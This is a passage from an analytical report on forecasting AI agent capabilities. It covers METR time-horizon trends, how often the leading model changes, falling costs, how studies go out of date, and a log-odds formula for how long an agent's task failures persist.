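On the faster trend, sometime between April 2027 and February 2028 models would reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a work month. That range reflects variation between models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks, so the true range is wider. The record so far suggests that a recent trend can be trusted to within a few months for forecasts less than a year ahead, and that longer forecasts depend on which trend is chosen.

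### How quickly a leading model is overtaken

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a claim that some model is the best will probably be out of date within two months.

An overtaken model is usually only slightly worse than the new leader. The index rises by about 14 points a year, or roughly two points in seven weeks, while a doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five points. Malo and colleagues found that the intervals of the leading models overlap, so some changes of lead may not reflect a real difference. Twelve of the models on the index came out in September 2026 alone.

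Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by about four months on average, which at recent rates is one doubling of the time horizon. A researcher who tests an open model, perhaps so that others can repeat the experiment exactly, therefore starts that far behind the frontier. The lag may differ for long coding tasks.

A claim that agents are too expensive can become outdated even faster. On Aider, a benchmark of short coding exercises, Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run scoring at least 60% cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. The price fell by a factor of 39 in eight months, halving about every six weeks. This is the price of one fixed result on one benchmark, and companies usually spend part of such savings on harder work. For example, OpenAI's researchers used far more agent work, measured by value, in October 2026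 than in August.

### How studies age

Studies take months to run and write up, and new models come out in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, before METR had finished the developer trial in which most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The last column below shows how much horizons grow during each delay if they double every four months.

| Study | Newest main model | Published | Delay | Growth in horizons |
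|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first developer trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| METR's review by maintainers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | March 2026 | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Malo and colleagues' horizon data | A model from April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months | 2.8 times |

Readers keep citing a study for years. Eighteen months after a model's release, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 23. The benchmark used to judge the model can also become obsolete in that time, as SWE-bench Pro did in less than a year.

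Some findings in an old study go out of date faster than others. The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial applied to particular tools, and for the developers who returned for the second trial, the estimate had become an 18% speed-up, though with a wide interval. The first trial also found that developers misjudged how much AI was helping them, and because that finding is about people, a better model doesn't necessarily make it obsolete. The finding that maintainers rejected about half the code that passed its tests falls between these two, because a model can learn to write better code, but only a new review would show whether it has.

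Evidence that agents can do a task stays valid longer than evidence that they can't. If an agent built a working compiler in February 2026, later models don't change the fact that agents can build one. A failure that month shows only that a particular model, in a particular scaffold, didn't build one.

### How long "it cannot do this" lasts

METR's S-shaped curve gives an estimate of how long a failure will remain typical. On that curve, doubling an agent's horizon has the same effect on its chances as halving the length of the task. Each doubling adds the slope b to the log-odds of success, L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). With a doubling time of D months, the wait until success rises from one rate to another is:

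wait = D × (L(target) − L(now)) / b

Suppose agents now complete a certain kind of task 20% of the time, the slope is 0.4 per doubling (about that of METR's first curve for Claude Opus 4.5), and the doubling time is 3.6 months.

1. The log-odds are −1.39 at 20%, 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%.
2. Going from 20% to 50% takes 1.39/0.4, or 3.5 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 12 months.
3. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/0.4, or 6.9 doublings, which is about 25 months.

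Other slopes and growth rates change the wait considerably. Malo and colleagues give horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% for the best model on METR's chart, from April 2026, which imply a slope of about 0.56. That slope is uncertain because the 17.4-hour estimate is above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable.

| Success rate required | Slope 0.4, doubling in 3.6 months | Slope 0.56, doubling in 3.6 months | Slope 0.4, doubling in 6.8 months |
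|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 25 months | 18 months | 47 months |
| 95% | 39 months | 28 months | 74 months |

If the slope and growth rate are constant, a success rate takes twice as long to rise from 20% to 80% as from 20% to 50%, because 20% and 80% are equally far from 50% in log-odds. A claim that agents can't do something therefore becomes outdated quickly when an occasional success is useful, as in a search for a faster algorithm that a program can check, but it holds for much longer when the agent has to succeed nearly every time.

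Past results provide a rough test of the first column's assumptions. The table compares how long four improvements took with how long the formula predicts they should have taken.

| Tasks | Success rate | Actual time | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 33% to 75% | 12 months | 16 months |
| SWE-bench Pro, best score | 23% to 80% | 8 months | 23 months |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 9 months |
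| OpenAI's internal tasks, 4 to 8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 months | 12 months |

All four measures improved faster than the formula predicts. Copied solutions and lenient tests may have raised scores on the two benchmarks, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Only SWE-bench Pro comes close to showing a full rise from 20% to 80%, and it is the least trustworthy of the four. The comparison therefore supports the one-year wait the formula predicts for occasional success, though that may be too long. It provides little support for the predicted two-year wait for reliability.

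The two-year wait depends on a constant slope, and OpenAI's records suggest that slopes can flatten. The 50% horizon doubled in 5 months and the 80% horizon in 19, according to the curves fitted to those records in the previous section. On the October curve, agents would complete 20% of tasks that take people about 18 hours. If both trends continued, the success rate on those tasks would reach 50% in about 15 months, but 80% only after nearly ten years. The ten-year figure is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the wait would be about two and a half years. At 38%, the 80% horizon would be shrinking, so agents would never reach 80% on the 18-hour tasks.

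The formula also describes averages over many tasks. An average of 20% could mean that agents always complete one task in five and never complete the rest, so a single new model might take a given task from impossible to reliable. METR's results for GPT-5 partly followed this pattern. And the formula assumes that the work resembles METR's tasks, with a clear goal, the necessary access and a result that software can check, so it doesn't predict when agents will learn to choose a good research question.

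The forecast also depends on an accurate starting success rate. With 20 successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95% interval is about 12% to 28%, and the wait for a 50% success rate could be anywhere from 8 to 18 months. Many claims that an agent can't do a task rest on far fewer attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, and ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so someone who stops after a few failures may call a task impossible when the agent can already do it sometimes.
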